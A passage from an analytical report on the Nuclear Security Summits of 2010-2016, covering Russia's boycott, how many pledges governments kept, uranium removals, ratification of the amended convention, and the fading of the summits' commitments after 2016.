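The ministry also said Russia would concentrate on the IAEA, which was preparing its own high-level conference for 2016. It did not mention Ukraine, which outsiders generally thought was the real reason for the boycott. Samore said nuclear security had become "a victim of geopolitics", and BASIC also blamed Russia's worsening relations with the West. Luongo saw the boycott as another step in winding down cooperation with the United States.

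The order of events suggests that both explanations are partly right. Russia had begun to reduce its cooperation in 2013, so Ukraine cannot be the only cause. Yet Russia attended the Hague summit within days of annexing Crimea, and it decided to leave the process only after seven more months of conflict with the West. The dispute over working groups gave it a reasonable public objection, but it had tolerated American leadership at three earlier summits.

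The American reply was mild. The White House press secretary, Josh Earnest, regretted the decision and said that "the door remains open" to later meetings. Jen Psaki, the State Department's spokeswoman, said the two countries were still working productively on nuclear security through other channels, and also mentioned their work on Syria's chemical weapons and Iran's nuclear programme. Luongo was more pessimistic, saying, "You can't throw a life preserver to someone floating away from you."

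Russia did not reverse its decision. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov confirmed it on November 21, according to Interfax's *Russia is not involved in preparations for nuclear security summit* (2014). In January 2016, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova repeated that the meetings "have played their role", according to Interfax's *Russia to take no part in Nuclear Security Summit in Washington*.

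Most of the bilateral work ended as well. Russia announced in 2014 that it would sign no new contracts with the United States to improve security at nuclear sites in Russia, and the existing ones expired at the end of that year. A CSIS article describes Russia as still active in the Global Initiative, so the article's claim that Russia cut off "all" nuclear security cooperation is too strong.

### What the boycott cost

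Russia has the world's largest stock of nuclear material, according to Reif and Horner. The United States had about 600 tonnes of HEU, so Russia probably held at least a third of the world total, which Tobey puts at almost 1,900 tonnes of HEU and plutonium. Holgate's figure of 98 percent therefore did not apply to the last summit, in Washington in 2016, where the countries attending held perhaps two thirds of the material, or less.

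The summit went ahead much as planned, and no other government joined Russia's boycott. Brookings' *Takeaways from Obama's last Nuclear Security Summit* records that 52 countries agreed on a communiqué and on plans for all five bodies, including the one Russia co-chaired. They also set up a contact group of senior officials to follow up on the commitments. Japan finished removing HEU and plutonium fuel from a research site, the largest single removal of the series.

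Russia's boycott probably made little difference to security at Russian sites in the short run. While it attended, Russia had denied having any vulnerable material, had signed few gift baskets and had not joined the pledge on implementation. It might have joined the pledge in 2016, as China and India did, but its conduct since 2013 makes this unlikely. The boycott did more harm to the plans that the summit handed on, because Russia had never agreed to them and later opposed efforts at the IAEA to build on the summits.

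The end of the bilateral contracts was the more serious loss. American money had paid for upgrades at Russian sites before the first summit, and the later contracts had kept specialists from the two countries working together. After 2014 Russia alone had to pay to maintain alarms and fences and train guards, and the Americans had far fewer ways to find out whether it did.

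## What the nuclear summits changed: pledges kept, material removed and treaties ratified

By the time the summits ended in 2016, governments had made hundreds of promises and, by their own accounts, kept most of them. We can't tell from these accounts how much of the work would have happened without the summits. The dates of uranium removals and treaty ratifications are more useful, because we can use them to compare the summit years with earlier years, and the participants with countries that never attended.

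### How many pledges, and how many kept

In a fact sheet on the 2016 summit, the White House reported that participants had made over 260 national commitments at the first three summits and carried out more than three quarters of them. It counted nearly 90 more in 2016. Two years later, Kutchesfahani and colleagues counted more than 935 commitments, ranging from 8 to 30 per country, with an average of 18.

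The totals differ mainly because Kutchesfahani and colleagues counted much more than promises. They profiled each of the 53 countries, mostly from the progress reports that governments had submitted to the summits, and added statements from IAEA meetings. They then sent drafts to the embassies in Washington, which could confirm details and suggest further projects. Algeria's profile includes a commitment to use only LEU, a new master's course in nuclear security and several IAEA meetings the country had hosted. The profiles show what each country worked on, but they can't be used to calculate a completion rate because many entries are things a government reported having done rather than promises.

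Cann and colleagues count 60 national pledges from the 2010 summit and write that governments had fulfilled more than 90 percent of them by the Seoul summit. In another count of the 2010 pledges, over 80 percent were complete and about 10 percent were under way. The two results nearly agree if pledges under way count as fulfilled.

The counts for 2016 are much further apart. Tobey counted about 12 new national commitments, the White House nearly 90, and Kutchesfahani and colleagues over 100. The sharp drop Tobey reported may therefore be due as much to his definition of a new commitment as to summit fatigue.

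Even an accurate completion rate would be weak evidence of success. Governments chose their own pledges, and a government that had to report to other leaders in two years had good reason to choose something it could finish. Cann and colleagues also note that leaders could bring actions their country "had recently completed", so a pledge could already be fulfilled when it was announced.

The rate also gives every pledge the same weight. Suppose a country pledges to ratify a treaty, host a workshop, give money to the IAEA and convert a reactor that runs on HEU. If it does everything except convert the reactor, it has kept 75 percent of its pledges, but the reactor still runs on HEU.

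Self-reporting probably raises the rate further, since a government could leave a broken promise out of its progress report. This matters more for promises to improve training or strengthen security culture than for promises to remove uranium or ratify a treaty, which outsiders can check.

Governments seem to have kept a smaller share of their later pledges. If they kept 54 of the 60 pledges from 2010 (90 percent) and about 195 of the 260 from the first three summits, they had kept roughly 70 percent of those from 2012 and 2014. Some of the later pledges were only two years old, so the lower rate doesn't show that governments had become less reliable.

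### How much material left

Cann and colleagues write that countries recovered or eliminated more than 1,500 kilograms of HEU and separated plutonium between the first summit and early 2016. That is enough for at least 60 bombs at 25 kilograms each. Tobey gives a total of more than three tonnes for the summit period. The White House said that enough material for over 150 weapons was removed from more than 50 facilities in 30 countries. Its estimate is closer to Tobey's total.

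Part of the gap comes from Japan, which removed over 500 kilograms just before the 2016 summit, after Cann and colleagues had finished counting. The rest is unexplained, so the total is uncertain by a factor of almost two. None of these figures can include all the HEU that participants got rid of, since the United States alone reported diluting 13 tonnes of its own during the period.

The number of countries with weapons-usable material fell from 32 in 2010 to 24 at the end of 2015, according to Cann and colleagues. Two more countries had given up their material by 2018. The decline is also commonly measured from more than 50 countries, a figure that dates from long before the summits. Kutchesfahani and colleagues, for example, write that summit commitments sped up removals "such that today, only 22 countries" have such material, down from more than 50. At least 18 countries had already given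 up their material by 2010, so nearly two thirds of that decline came before the leaders first met.

Sources also differ on what counts as a cleared country. Kutchesfahani and colleagues list Switzerland as free of HEU from September 2015, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) still ranks it among the countries with at least 1 kilogram of weapons-usable material. In 2016 NTI described Switzerland more cautiously, as free of "category 1 material", the IAEA's class for the largest and most dangerous quantities. A country can leave that class and still have a few kilograms.

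### Would the uranium have left anyway?

American programmes had already removed about two tonnes of material by the end of 2008, so removals were possible without a summit. The Department of Energy's target for 2019, set before Obama took office, required removing about another 220 kilograms each year.

At that rate, the department would have removed nearly 1,300 kilograms between the first summit and January 2016. The 1,500 kilograms that Cann and colleagues report is only slightly more than the old plan, whereas Tobey's three tonnes is more than double. This comparison is rough because the plan and the later counts may not cover exactly the same shipments. It suggests that the summits sped up an existing programme, but how much depends heavily on which total is right.

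Research reactor conversions slowed. Tobey reports that nine reactors switched from HEU to LEU between 2009 and 2014, compared with 18 in the previous five years. Closures increased, mainly in Russia, and some of the remaining reactors were still waiting for the new fuel.

Weeks before the last summit, Obama also proposed a budget that cut funding for nuclear security cooperation by 24 percent. His officials argued that many projects were complete and that work in Russia had ended. Tobey replies that in 2013 the administration still expected to spend almost twice as much in fiscal year 2017 as it eventually requested.

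Fourteen countries gave up their last highly enriched uranium, including five that never attended a summit. Of those five, Serbia finished in December 2010, Austria in December 2012, Jamaica and Uzbekistan in September 2015, and Ghana in August 2017.

The nine participants' completion dates suggest that the summits worked as deadlines. Mexico and Ukraine finished in March 2012, the month of the Seoul summit, and Argentina finished in April 2016, the month the last summit ended. None of the five outside countries finished in the month of a summit. Nine countries are too few for a firm conclusion, and Indonesia and Poland finished a few months after the last summit. Still, the pattern fits the officials' account of projects that lacked only final approval.

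The countries outside the summits are also an imperfect control group. Obama's goal covered vulnerable material everywhere, and the American officials who arranged removals from participants also worked with non-participants. If the summits gave these officials more support at home, Serbia and Ghana may have benefited without attending.

### The amendment to the convention

The CPPNM Amendment allows a better comparison because every ratification has a date registered with the IAEA. The table uses these dates to compare summit participants with other countries.

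| Period | Summit participants that joined | Other countries that joined |
|---|---|---|
| July 2005 to March 2010 | 18 of 53 (34 percent) | 16 of about 100 (16 percent) |
| April 2010 to April 2016 | 29 of the remaining 35 (83 percent) | 39 of about 85 remaining (about 45 percent) |
| Total | 47 of 53 (89 percent) | 55 of about 100 (about 55 percent) |

The totals for other countries are approximate and cover only members of the original convention. They are based on a World Nuclear News article, *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force*, which reported that 50 members had not yet joined the amendment when it took effect. At most six of those 50 were summit participants.

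Participants were much more likely than other countries to ratify the amendment during the summit years, but they had also been more likely to ratify it before. The White House had invited many countries with nuclear industries and an interest in the subject, which were more likely to ratify anyway. Between the two periods, the yearly chance that a country that had not yet ratified would do so roughly tripled in both groups. On these figures alone, the summits might have had no effect on ratification, or they might have influenced countries that never attended about as much as those that did.

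The pace at which countries joined the amendment in the last weeks before it reached its threshold suggests that the summits had a real effect. Eleven countries joined from March 11 to April 8, 2016, compared with an average of less than one a month over the previous six years. Six of them joined from March 30 to April 1, just before or during the Washington summit. Eight of the 11 had never attended a summit, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that summit countries had been seeking the last ratifications the amendment needed. Pakistan joined a week before the summit. Cann and colleagues had just described it as the only summit participant to have taken no action on either of the two main nuclear security treaties.

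Tabirian (2016), in *CPPNM Amendment to Enter Into Force Next Month*, reports that Nicaragua's ratification brought the number of ratifying states to the required 102. The threshold had risen from 94 in mid-2009 because more countries had joined the original convention. At the pace of the year before the first summit, the amendment would have reached 102 members in early 2017. At the average pace since 2005, it would not have done so until 2019. The summits plausibly brought the 102nd ratification forward by between nine months and a little over three years.

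Membership tripled during the summit years, from 34 at the end of March 2010. Kutchesfahani and colleagues credit the summit process with a larger "five-fold increase" in ratifications between 2009 and 2016, but they count from the beginning of 2009, when there were 22 members. The United States, which had started the summits, did not ratify until July 2015.

The effect of ratification on security also depended on each government. Belgium declared when it joined that the amendment's twelve principles of protection were guidelines and did not "in themselves, constitute legal obligations". A decade after the amendment took effect, 16 of its members had still not named an authority responsible for carrying it out, according to NTI's *What the data shows* (2026). Five members with nuclear facilities or weapons-usable material, including India and South Africa, had not sent the IAEA the required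 report on their laws.

Membership of the nuclear terrorism convention also appears to have roughly doubled. It had 54 members in 2009, and the figures that Kutchesfahani and colleagues published in 2018 add up to 112. Holgate's claim in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that membership more than tripled during the summit period therefore seems too high.

### Was the remaining material better guarded?

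The summits aimed mainly to stop theft, but removals could do that only at the sites they emptied, and most material stayed where it was. Tobey reports that 32 buildings with weapons-usable material received security improvements during the summit years, and that 328 border crossings received radiation detectors. Kutchesfahani and colleagues found that nearly three dozen countries had passed new nuclear security laws or updated their regulations.

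These are real changes, but nobody published tests showing whether the improved sites could now stop a competent group of thieves. The next best evidence would be reviews by outside experts, which became only slightly more common. Kutchesfahani and colleagues count 27 IAEA IPPAS missions between 2010 and 2016, about four a year, compared with 48 in the previous 14 years, between three and four a year. None of the 27 went to Africa, although South Africa had hundreds of kilograms of HEU at Pelindaba.

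The number of thefts is also hard to interpret. The Belfer Center's *Revitalizing Nuclear Security in an Era of Uncertainty*, a Harvard study of the two years after the last summit, reports no seizures of stolen HEU or plutonium since 2011. Thieves may have been finding less to steal, but seizures had always been rare, and police find only some of what is missing. The Harvard researchers had little confidence that the earlier leaks had been stopped, because little was publicly known about them.

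They also thought that terrorists posed a somewhat smaller nuclear threat in 2018 than in 2016, partly because the Islamic State and al Qaeda had suffered military defeats. Any fall in the danger of nuclear terrorism was therefore partly due to causes other than security at nuclear sites.

### Did the gains last?

The countries that gave up their weapons-usable material have generally stayed free of it, which is the most durable result of the removals. A country that has shipped out its uranium and converted its reactor would need a new supplier or an enrichment plant to get more. NTI (2023) counted 22 countries with at least 1 kilogram of weapons-usable material, the same number as in 2018, and NTI's 2026 count was also 22, so the number has stopped falling but has not risen. Ukraine's uranium was gone before Russia annexed Crimea.

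NTI's Nuclear Security Index, which has scored countries since 2012, shows a less stable picture of security where material remains. It rates each country out of 100, based largely on its regulations, international commitments and amount of material, so it is a better guide to a country's rules than to how well its guards perform.

Scores improved substantially between 2012 and 2018, then progress slowed sharply. Neakrase, writing for NTI about the 2020 edition, linked the slowdown to the loss of the summits as a "driving force". The timing supports this only in part. Scores kept improving for two years after the last summit, perhaps because new regulations take time. But NTI had already found in 2016 that progress had slowed over the previous two years, while the summits were still under way.

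NTI's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security* reports that the median score of countries with weapons-usable material fell by 2.5 points in the 2023 edition of its index, the first such fall in the index's history. By 2026, the United States had lost another 10 points, the largest drop for any country between two editions, and Russia had lost seven. NTI blames the suspension of international cooperation, growing stocks of material and weaker oversight, and mentions three executive orders of 2025 that undermined the independence of the American nuclear regulator. In *Russia and United States Retreat from Nuclear Security* (2026), NTI's president, Christine Wormuth, called the two countries' retreat a "historic lapse in nuclear security leadership".

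Of the 22 countries with material, ten improved their scores between 2023 and 2026, four stayed the same and eight got worse. Britain, for instance, gained five points. However, Russia and the United States have by far the largest stocks, so a loss of oversight there matters more than an equal gain in Norway.

Ten years after India signed the pledge to strengthen nuclear security implementation, it scored 37 points in the 2026 index, ahead of only Iran and North Korea, and still had no regulation requiring nuclear facilities to keep inventory records. China, which signed at the same time, scored 65. India may have made other improvements after signing, but its case shows that a government could sign the pledge and leave a basic gap in its rules for a decade.

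The world's HEU stock fell by 6 percent between 2023 and 2026, to about 1,254 tonnes, though six countries together added more than five tonnes. The growth in plutonium stocks is a larger setback. France has accumulated 32.9 tonnes of separated civilian plutonium since 2020, more than ten times the total of HEU and plutonium that Tobey credits to the summit period. This comparison may exaggerate the change in risk, because a few large French plants may be much easier to protect than dozens of university reactors. But the leaders had agreed in 2014 to encourage countries to keep plutonium stocks to a minimum, which evidently did not restrain France.

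Holgate, who designed the summits, now describes nuclear security as "in a phase of regression". In *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities* (2025), Holgate considers this partly natural because policymakers have turned to newer risks and the earlier work made so much progress. That explanation is reasonable for the removals, which end once a country has given up all its uranium, but weaker for guarding and regulation, which need staff and money every year.

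### What the summits can take credit for

The White House claimed that the progress "would almost certainly not all have transpired" without the pressure of summits. This is easy to accept, because it would be true if even one project had depended on the summits, but it is harder to say which results depended on them.

We can be highly confident that the summits led some governments to act sooner than they would have otherwise. Ukraine gave up its uranium just before the Seoul summit after a decade of talks, and six countries joined the amendment within three days of the last summit's opening. We can also be confident that the summits made governments more open about their work. Cann and colleagues write that regular reporting had mostly consisted of submissions to the Resolution 1540 committee and a paragraph in a speech at the IAEA. At the summits, nearly every participant published a report,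 often several pages long.

The larger totals warrant moderate confidence. The summits probably increased the pace at which HEU left participating countries, but the removal programme was older, had its own targets and also worked in countries that were not invited. The summits probably also brought the amendment into force earlier, perhaps by one to three years. In both cases, participants already differed from other countries before the first summit, so simply comparing the two groups overstates the effect of attending. The summits may deserve similar credit for governments' extra contributions to the IAEA. Yearly contributions to its Nuclear Security Fund ranged from 18 million to 47.5 million euros between 2011 and 2016, and Holgate attributes the increase to summit pledges.

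It is much less certain that the summits made the remaining material harder to steal or a nuclear attack less likely. The White House said the international community had made it "harder than ever" for terrorists to acquire nuclear weapons. That may be true, and removing the uranium from a poorly guarded reactor certainly helps. But the governments had refused both inspections and a common form for their reports. Outsiders could confirm that a shipment had left or that a parliament had ratified a treaty, but they could not check whether the guards at the remaining sites would respond to an alarm.

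## The planned ending in 2016 and the handover to standing institutions

As the leaders had planned, there was no further summit after April 2016 to serve as a deadline. They wrote in their final communiqué that the meeting "marks the end of the Nuclear Security Summit process in this format", though the earlier communiqués and the 2010 Work Plan would continue to guide them.

### Why the leaders stopped

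Fatigue was one reason the leaders agreed that the 2016 summit would be the last. Holgate writes in her 2018 essay for Kutchesfahani and colleagues that it "clearly drove" the decision. Obama's term was also running out, and the series depended so heavily on him that its future under anyone else was uncertain. Moretti points out in *Some reflections on nuclear security diplomacy* that none of the candidates to succeed him had shown any willingness to organise more summits. If the leaders had not agreed on an end date, the series might have lapsed with no preparation for what came after it.

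The organisers also had a more positive reason for ending the summits. According to Holgate, one of the summits' two goals was to "energize, elevate, enhance, and empower" the organisations already working on nuclear security. Most of these had a wider membership than the summits and would continue working after leaders moved on to other subjects. A permanent summit would have competed with them, as many diplomats had feared in 2010.

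The other goal, getting specific pledges from governments, depended on the summits continuing. Moretti warned that governments would have less reason to achieve results once they had no summit at which to present them. Experts disagreed about how much this mattered. Some wanted leaders to stay involved, and *A New Era for Nuclear Security* (Malin and Roth, 2016) suggested short meetings alongside the G20, as did Tobey. Others thought that the sherpas had done the substantive work, so officials could carry on without their leaders. The ten years since then have been a fairly good test of that view.

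The leaders left open the possibility of more summits. Under the Obama administration's *Joint Statement on Sustaining Action To Strengthen Global Nuclear Security* (2016), a group of senior officials would keep meeting and could recommend new ones. India also promised to host a 2018 summit on terrorism involving weapons of mass destruction, but according to Roth's *Recalibrating the Path to Nuclear Security* (2024), it had not done so by 2020.

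### Five Action Plans without new powers

The leaders endorsed an Action Plan for each of five bodies: the UN, the IAEA, INTERPOL, the Global Initiative and the Global Partnership. They could not give these bodies orders, since each has its own members and way of making decisions. Each plan therefore listed actions that the summit states would voluntarily promote as members. Moretti notes that the plans contained no proposals to widen any body's mandate. Malin and Roth judged within about two months that the plans had not significantly strengthened the system.

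Under its plan, INTERPOL was to share information on nuclear threats, support investigations and train police. Kutchesfahani and colleagues report that by 2018 it was analysing smuggling data, helping police and customs work together at ports and airports, and improving detection in Colombia, Jordan, Mexico, Peru and Ukraine. Davenport considers some of this work significant. INTERPOL probably had an easier task than the other bodies, because it could run a police course with a budget and a willing host, without needing every member to agree on a text.

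Davenport thought the UN did relatively little. Its plan concentrated on Resolution 1540, which sets a general duty for states to protect nuclear material, and called for a high-level meeting in 2017 to review the nuclear terrorism convention. In December 2017 the UN hosted a meeting for the tenth anniversary of the convention's entry into force, where governments compared their laws. In 2022 the Security Council extended the resolution and its group of experts until 2032. But Holgate wrote in 2025 that governments were still slow to carry out the resolution and that disputes among the Council's permanent members had hampered the experts.

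The IAEA had the longest plan. In 2017 it reported that since the summit it had helped with security at eight major public events, lent or given more than 150 pieces of detection equipment for them and developed ten new online courses. This was useful work, but the agency already did work of this kind. It had more trouble with tasks closely linked to the summits, which Davenport blames on competing priorities, a shortage of money and resentment of the summits among countries that had not been invited.

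The Global Partnership, which funds projects, has since turned to chemical and biological threats, according to Holgate. The pandemic contributed to a wider shift, as governments worried about weapons of mass destruction became more interested in biosecurity and had less money for nuclear work.

The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism was quite active at first. By 2018 it had 88 member countries and had held more than ten exercises and workshops since the last summit, some of them with INTERPOL or the UN. But the United States and Russia chaired it jointly, which became impossible after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. According to NTI, the initiative announced on its website that year that it was "pausing all official meetings" until further notice. Malin and Roth had warned in 2016 that many important steps would need Moscow's cooperation in all five bodies.

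A new group, the Global Forum to Prevent Radiological and Nuclear Terrorism, has taken the initiative's place. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026) lists Finland, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States among the forum's members. The forum was still new in mid-2025, so it has little record to judge. The old initiative was unusual because it gave Russian and American officials a reason to work together on nuclear terrorism. The forum was founded because they could no longer do so, which makes it unlikely to restore that cooperation.

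### The Contact Group

The Nuclear Security Contact Group was meant to preserve the sherpas' network. Thirty-nine countries founded it at the last summit, together with INTERPOL and the UN. Israel had joined by October 2016, when Canada sent the group's principles to the IAEA on behalf of 40 governments. Each government would name a senior official with enough authority to take part, and these officials would meet once a year beside the IAEA's General Conference in Vienna, which most of their governments attended anyway.

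Under the founding statement, the group would discuss new problems, keep in touch with industry and outside experts, and decide on any further steps. Above all, it would promote and assess governments' progress on their earlier promises, from the communiqués to the gift baskets. No other body was responsible for following up on all of these promises together. But the statement did not require members to submit reports, so the group had to rely on whatever governments chose to tell it.

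Some of the countries that were hardest to persuade did not join at the founding. Pakistan stayed out, as did Brazil, Egypt, Indonesia and South Africa, which all signed the statement on disarmament at the same summit. Russia did not attend the summit. China and India joined, which was encouraging because they had signed few joint pledges before 2016.

Canada chaired the group first, then Jordan. In 2018 Holgate expected Hungary and Argentina to take over, and she warned that it would be hard to find the right mix of former sherpas, ambassadors and new people. By the IAEA's conference in February 2020, the group was "floundering as it searched for new leadership", in Roth's words. In June 2025 Holgate called it "moribund".

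The group's decline is evidence against the idea that officials could carry on without their leaders. Its members had the same kind of experience as the sherpas and, at least on paper, similar authority. But a sherpa worked for a leader who would soon meet other leaders and needed something to announce. An official in the Contact Group had no summit to prepare for and could neglect the work without embarrassing anyone. Malin and Roth had also expected the group's size to limit its discussions, and had proposed a small executive committee to run it. A committee might have helped the group find chairs, but it would not have given members a deadline.

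### Gift baskets as IAEA circulars

The organisers also wanted countries outside the summits to be able to join the gift baskets, so they used the IAEA's information circulars, or INFCIRCs. A government asks the agency to circulate a text to all members, and any member that agrees with it can then subscribe by letter. Nobody has to renegotiate the text, and no country can block it. Luxembourg, which had never attended a summit, joined the Contact Group this way in February 2017, and the IAEA circulated its letter the next month.

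Eleven baskets took this route. Davenport found that by mid-2021, ten of them had each gained only one to three signatories, mostly summit participants that had not signed earlier. The main exceptions were Luxembourg and Slovenia, which had not taken part in the summits and each signed several baskets. The eleventh basket, the Contact Group, gained eight members, five of them from outside the summits.

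Some of the low numbers make sense, because a country with no HEU gains little from signing a statement about reducing it. But nearly every country has hospitals with radioactive sources and borders that smugglers might cross, and the circulars on those subjects drew no more support.

According to Holgate, INFCIRC/908, on employees who might help thieves or saboteurs, was the only circular that new countries joined between about 2020 and mid-2025. More than two dozen countries had endorsed the original pledge in 2016, and Belgium and the United States issued a revised version in 2024. Roth complains that neither version commits a country to any specific measure, even those the IAEA recommends. This probably made the pledge easier to sign. It also had two governments that kept promoting it, as the more successful baskets had during the summits.

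INFCIRC/912, on reducing civilian HEU, came with a standard form for countries to report their holdings. Governments had refused to give this kind of comparable information in 2010. Twenty-one countries subscribe to the circular. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace looked at six of them that have HEU and found that only Australia and Norway had ever submitted the form. No country has submitted one since 2020, though France, Germany and Britain publish their HEU holdings by other means.

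The pledge on Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation, the most ambitious basket, also lost momentum. American diplomats repeatedly pressed important countries to announce at the IAEA's December 2016 conference that they were joining, but Holgate reports little action after China and India signed. By 2024 Roth listed the pledge among the commitments that had faded. Holgate writes that the promise of "demonstrably competent" security staff has almost disappeared from discussion.

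Governments still use this method. Two new joint statements from the IAEA's 2024 conference became circulars, including one on the role of security in the growth of nuclear power. The circulars seem to have worked better for joining a pledge than for reminding anyone that it existed.

### The IAEA's conferences

Supporters of the summits had the highest hopes for the IAEA's ministerial conferences on nuclear security. The agency held the first in 2013, during the summit series, and three more after the series ended. The numbers of ministers in the table come from Roth, and Holgate reports the decline in 2024.

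| Conference | Ministers | Ministerial declaration |
|---|---|---|
| July 2013 | 34 | Agreed |
| December 2016 | 47 | Agreed |
| February 2020 | 53 | Agreed |
| May 2024 | Fewer than before | Not agreed; the two co-presidents issued a statement |

Attendance grew until 2020, so governments were still interested in the meetings after the summits stopped, but they did less at them. The 2013 declaration contained no specific commitments, and Holgate writes that the lower ambition of the 2016 conference disappointed most supporters of the summits. The United States tried to bring the tradition of house gifts to Vienna, but few other governments followed. Power Technology reported that Bogdan Aurescu, the Romanian foreign minister and a co-president of the 2020 conference, praised its declaration as "concise, politically driven and forward-looking". Roth accepts that the conference was generally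 considered a success, but says it lacked the political weight of a summit and drew less commitment from governments.

More than 2,000 people from 142 countries attended the 2024 conference, by the IAEA's count, but for the first time in at least a decade the United States did not send a cabinet member. The countries failed to agree on a declaration. Diplomats told Roth that Iran objected to wording that promoted gender diversity, which had first appeared in the 2020 declaration. Every other country was prepared to accept the wording.

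Australia and Kazakhstan, the co-presidents, issued their own statement and invited governments to support it, which most did. It included some new points, such as the danger of armed attacks on nuclear plants, which had become urgent after Russian forces occupied the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine. Roth sees an advantage in this outcome, because the co-presidents could include points that would never have made it into a consensus text. The advantage was probably small. *States Discuss Nuclear Security at IAEA* (Davenport 2024) reports that they had just issued the draft declaration under another name, and Roth regrets that they did not go further once consensus had failed.

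The basic principle had changed little. In the IAEA's *Statement by the Co-Presidents of the International Conference on Nuclear Security 2024* (2024), Australia and Kazakhstan wrote that responsibility for nuclear security within a state "rests entirely with that State", almost the same words the agency had used in 2009. They supported another conference in 2028. The interval between conferences has grown from three years to four, so they are now half as frequent as the summits, which were held every two years.

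### The amended convention's review conference

The CPPNM Amendment gave governments one more occasion to meet. It required its members to hold a conference five years after it took effect, to review how they were carrying out the convention and whether it was still adequate. This was an improvement, because the parties to the original convention had reviewed it only once. The conference was due in 2021 and took place in Vienna in March 2022. According to the Stimson Center, it included an official session for non-governmental organisations.

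Holgate had hoped that governments would bring new pledges and progress reports to this conference, as they had to the summits. But the convention requires only one review. Further reviews take place only if a majority of the members ask for them, and they must be at least five years apart. The co-presidents of the 2024 conference supported a second review, which Holgate lists for 2027 in her calendar of coming events. She still sees it as a chance to get reports from governments and advises supporters to start preparing early.

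### Money and peer reviews since 2024

The IAEA pays for most of its nuclear security work from voluntary contributions, so the work depends on governments staying interested. Holgate wrote in June 2025 that the agency's Nuclear Security Fund had fewer donors and less money. She also wrote that one former summit host, which she did not name, had said openly that its focus on nuclear security was over.

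American funding matters most, because the United States has paid for much of the practical work in other countries. Its budgets for international nuclear security had been declining for years, and even Obama had proposed cutting them. Holgate writes that they took "a nosedive" in 2025, when the Trump administration cut programmes and staff in several departments and considered abolishing whole organisations. Having worked on these programmes for much of her career, she has good reason to dislike the cuts, but she also knows the budgets well.

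The United States has continued some of this work. The United States, Japan, Finland and the Netherlands were among those that made new contributions to the IAEA's fund in 2025, according to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace. American and Japanese specialists also finished converting a research facility at Kyoto University from HEU that year.

In November 2025, 146 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution supporting the IAEA's work, and only the United States and Russia voted against it. In the debate afterwards, the American delegation defended the US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June, so the vote may have had more to do with Iran than with support for nuclear security. Even so, two countries that had once led the Global Initiative together both opposed a resolution supporting the agency that was supposed to take over from the summits.

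Peer reviews have also become less frequent. The IAEA carried out five or six IPPAS missions a year before the pandemic, suspended them when travel stopped, and carried out three in 2024. In 2025 Bangladesh and Kenya hosted missions, Kenya for the first time. Pakistan, which did not sign the implementation pledge at any summit, announced that it would host one in 2026. The reviews are reaching some new countries, but at three a year, visiting each of the pledge's 35 original signatories once would take more than a decade.

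Governments have not abandoned the IAEA's role. The IAEA (2025) consulted its members on a new nuclear security plan for 2026 to 2029. At the IAEA Board of Governors meeting in March 2026, Japan repeated its strong support for the agency's central position (Shimizu, 2026). The agency has also started to revise its main recommendations on physical protection for the first time since 2011. Holgate will treat the result as a sign of the agency's health, since governments could use the revision to strengthen or weaken the guidance.

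### Why so many commitments faded

The handover was going badly before the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, so although both did a lot of damage, they cannot fully explain its problems. Holgate wrote in 2018 that momentum had slowed. By February 2020, before the pandemic had closed borders, the Contact Group was struggling and many of the Action Plans were incomplete.

Resentment among countries that had not been invited was one cause. Rafael Grossi, who now heads the IAEA and was then one of its senior officials, said in 2016 that it was "a problem" even to mention the summits at the agency, because some delegation would always object to taking "instructions from a club of 53 nations". The invitation list had helped the summits work, but it made their results harder to pass on. The summit states had tried to avoid this by opening the Contact Group and the circulars to everyone. By then,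 the uninvited countries had missed six years of discussion and could only join texts that other governments had written.

Holgate attributes the slow progress by 2018 partly to Russia's efforts to undermine anything that looked like a legacy of the summits. Russia had always said that nuclear security belonged at the IAEA, so its opposition there was particularly harmful. Disputes between Moscow and Washington have also blocked progress in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where exporting countries might have asked their customers for better security.

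The lack of a reporting duty also did damage, though less visibly. Nearly all the participants had submitted progress reports at Seoul, but nobody asked for them after 2016. Holgate cites NTI's 2023 finding that only 24 of 47 countries with significant nuclear facilities had publicly reported on their nuclear security in the previous two years. The two groups of countries differ, so the comparison is rough, but the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace also finds that governments have gradually published less about how they apply the IAEA's recommendations since the summits ended.

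Without reports, even the governments that had made the pledges could lose track of them. In 2018, two years after the last summit, Holgate observed that working-level officials "often seem to have forgotten about the pledges their leaders made". Companies also seem to have forgotten the promises they made at the industry summits held alongside the leaders' meetings. A general promise to follow IAEA guidance was easy to forget because no particular official was responsible for it and the people who had negotiated it moved to other jobs. A house gift, by contrast, was usually assigned to an official who had to finish it before the next summit.

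Holgate was the American ambassador to the IAEA at the time of the December 2016 conference, when the United States and others tried to base the ministerial declaration on the summit's Action Plan. She writes that the trouble came mostly from the summits' most active participants, who repeated their old arguments about funding, military material and disarmament. Many people had expected the trouble to come from the group's growth from about 50 countries to about 170.

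This is plausible, because the summits had never settled those arguments. The leaders had accepted vague wording on disarmament and military stocks partly because they had to publish a communiqué on a fixed day. Diplomats in Vienna were under less pressure and could reopen the same questions. The pledge on implementation provides independent evidence that the summit states were divided. At the end of 2016, at least 14 of the 53 had still not signed it, although no outsider was stopping them.

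But Holgate's explanation works better for the declarations than for the other losses. A dispute over disarmament can weaken a text that needs everyone's consent, but it does not explain why so few outsiders signed a circular on tracing smuggled uranium, which they could join without anyone's agreement. Resentment or lack of interest explains that better. An old summit dispute did not cause the failure in 2024 either, since the objection came from Iran, which had never attended a summit. Holgate helped choose the participants, so she might be inclined to play down the harm the invitation list did, though she does include resentment of the summits' "exclusivity" among the causes.

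The old disputes were therefore probably the main reason the IAEA's 2016 declaration was weak, and a smaller part of why the individual pledges faded. Most of those pledges required no new agreement, but somebody had to keep asking about them, and the governments had not given anyone the means to do so.

### What lasted

The removals of uranium and plutonium have lasted best, because a country that has given up its material does not have to keep guarding it. Holgate reports that all new research reactors now use LEU, even though no treaty requires it. The Dutch producer of medical isotopes missed the 2015 deadline in the gift basket, but all the major producers of the medical isotope molybdenum-99 have now stopped using HEU targets, according to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace.

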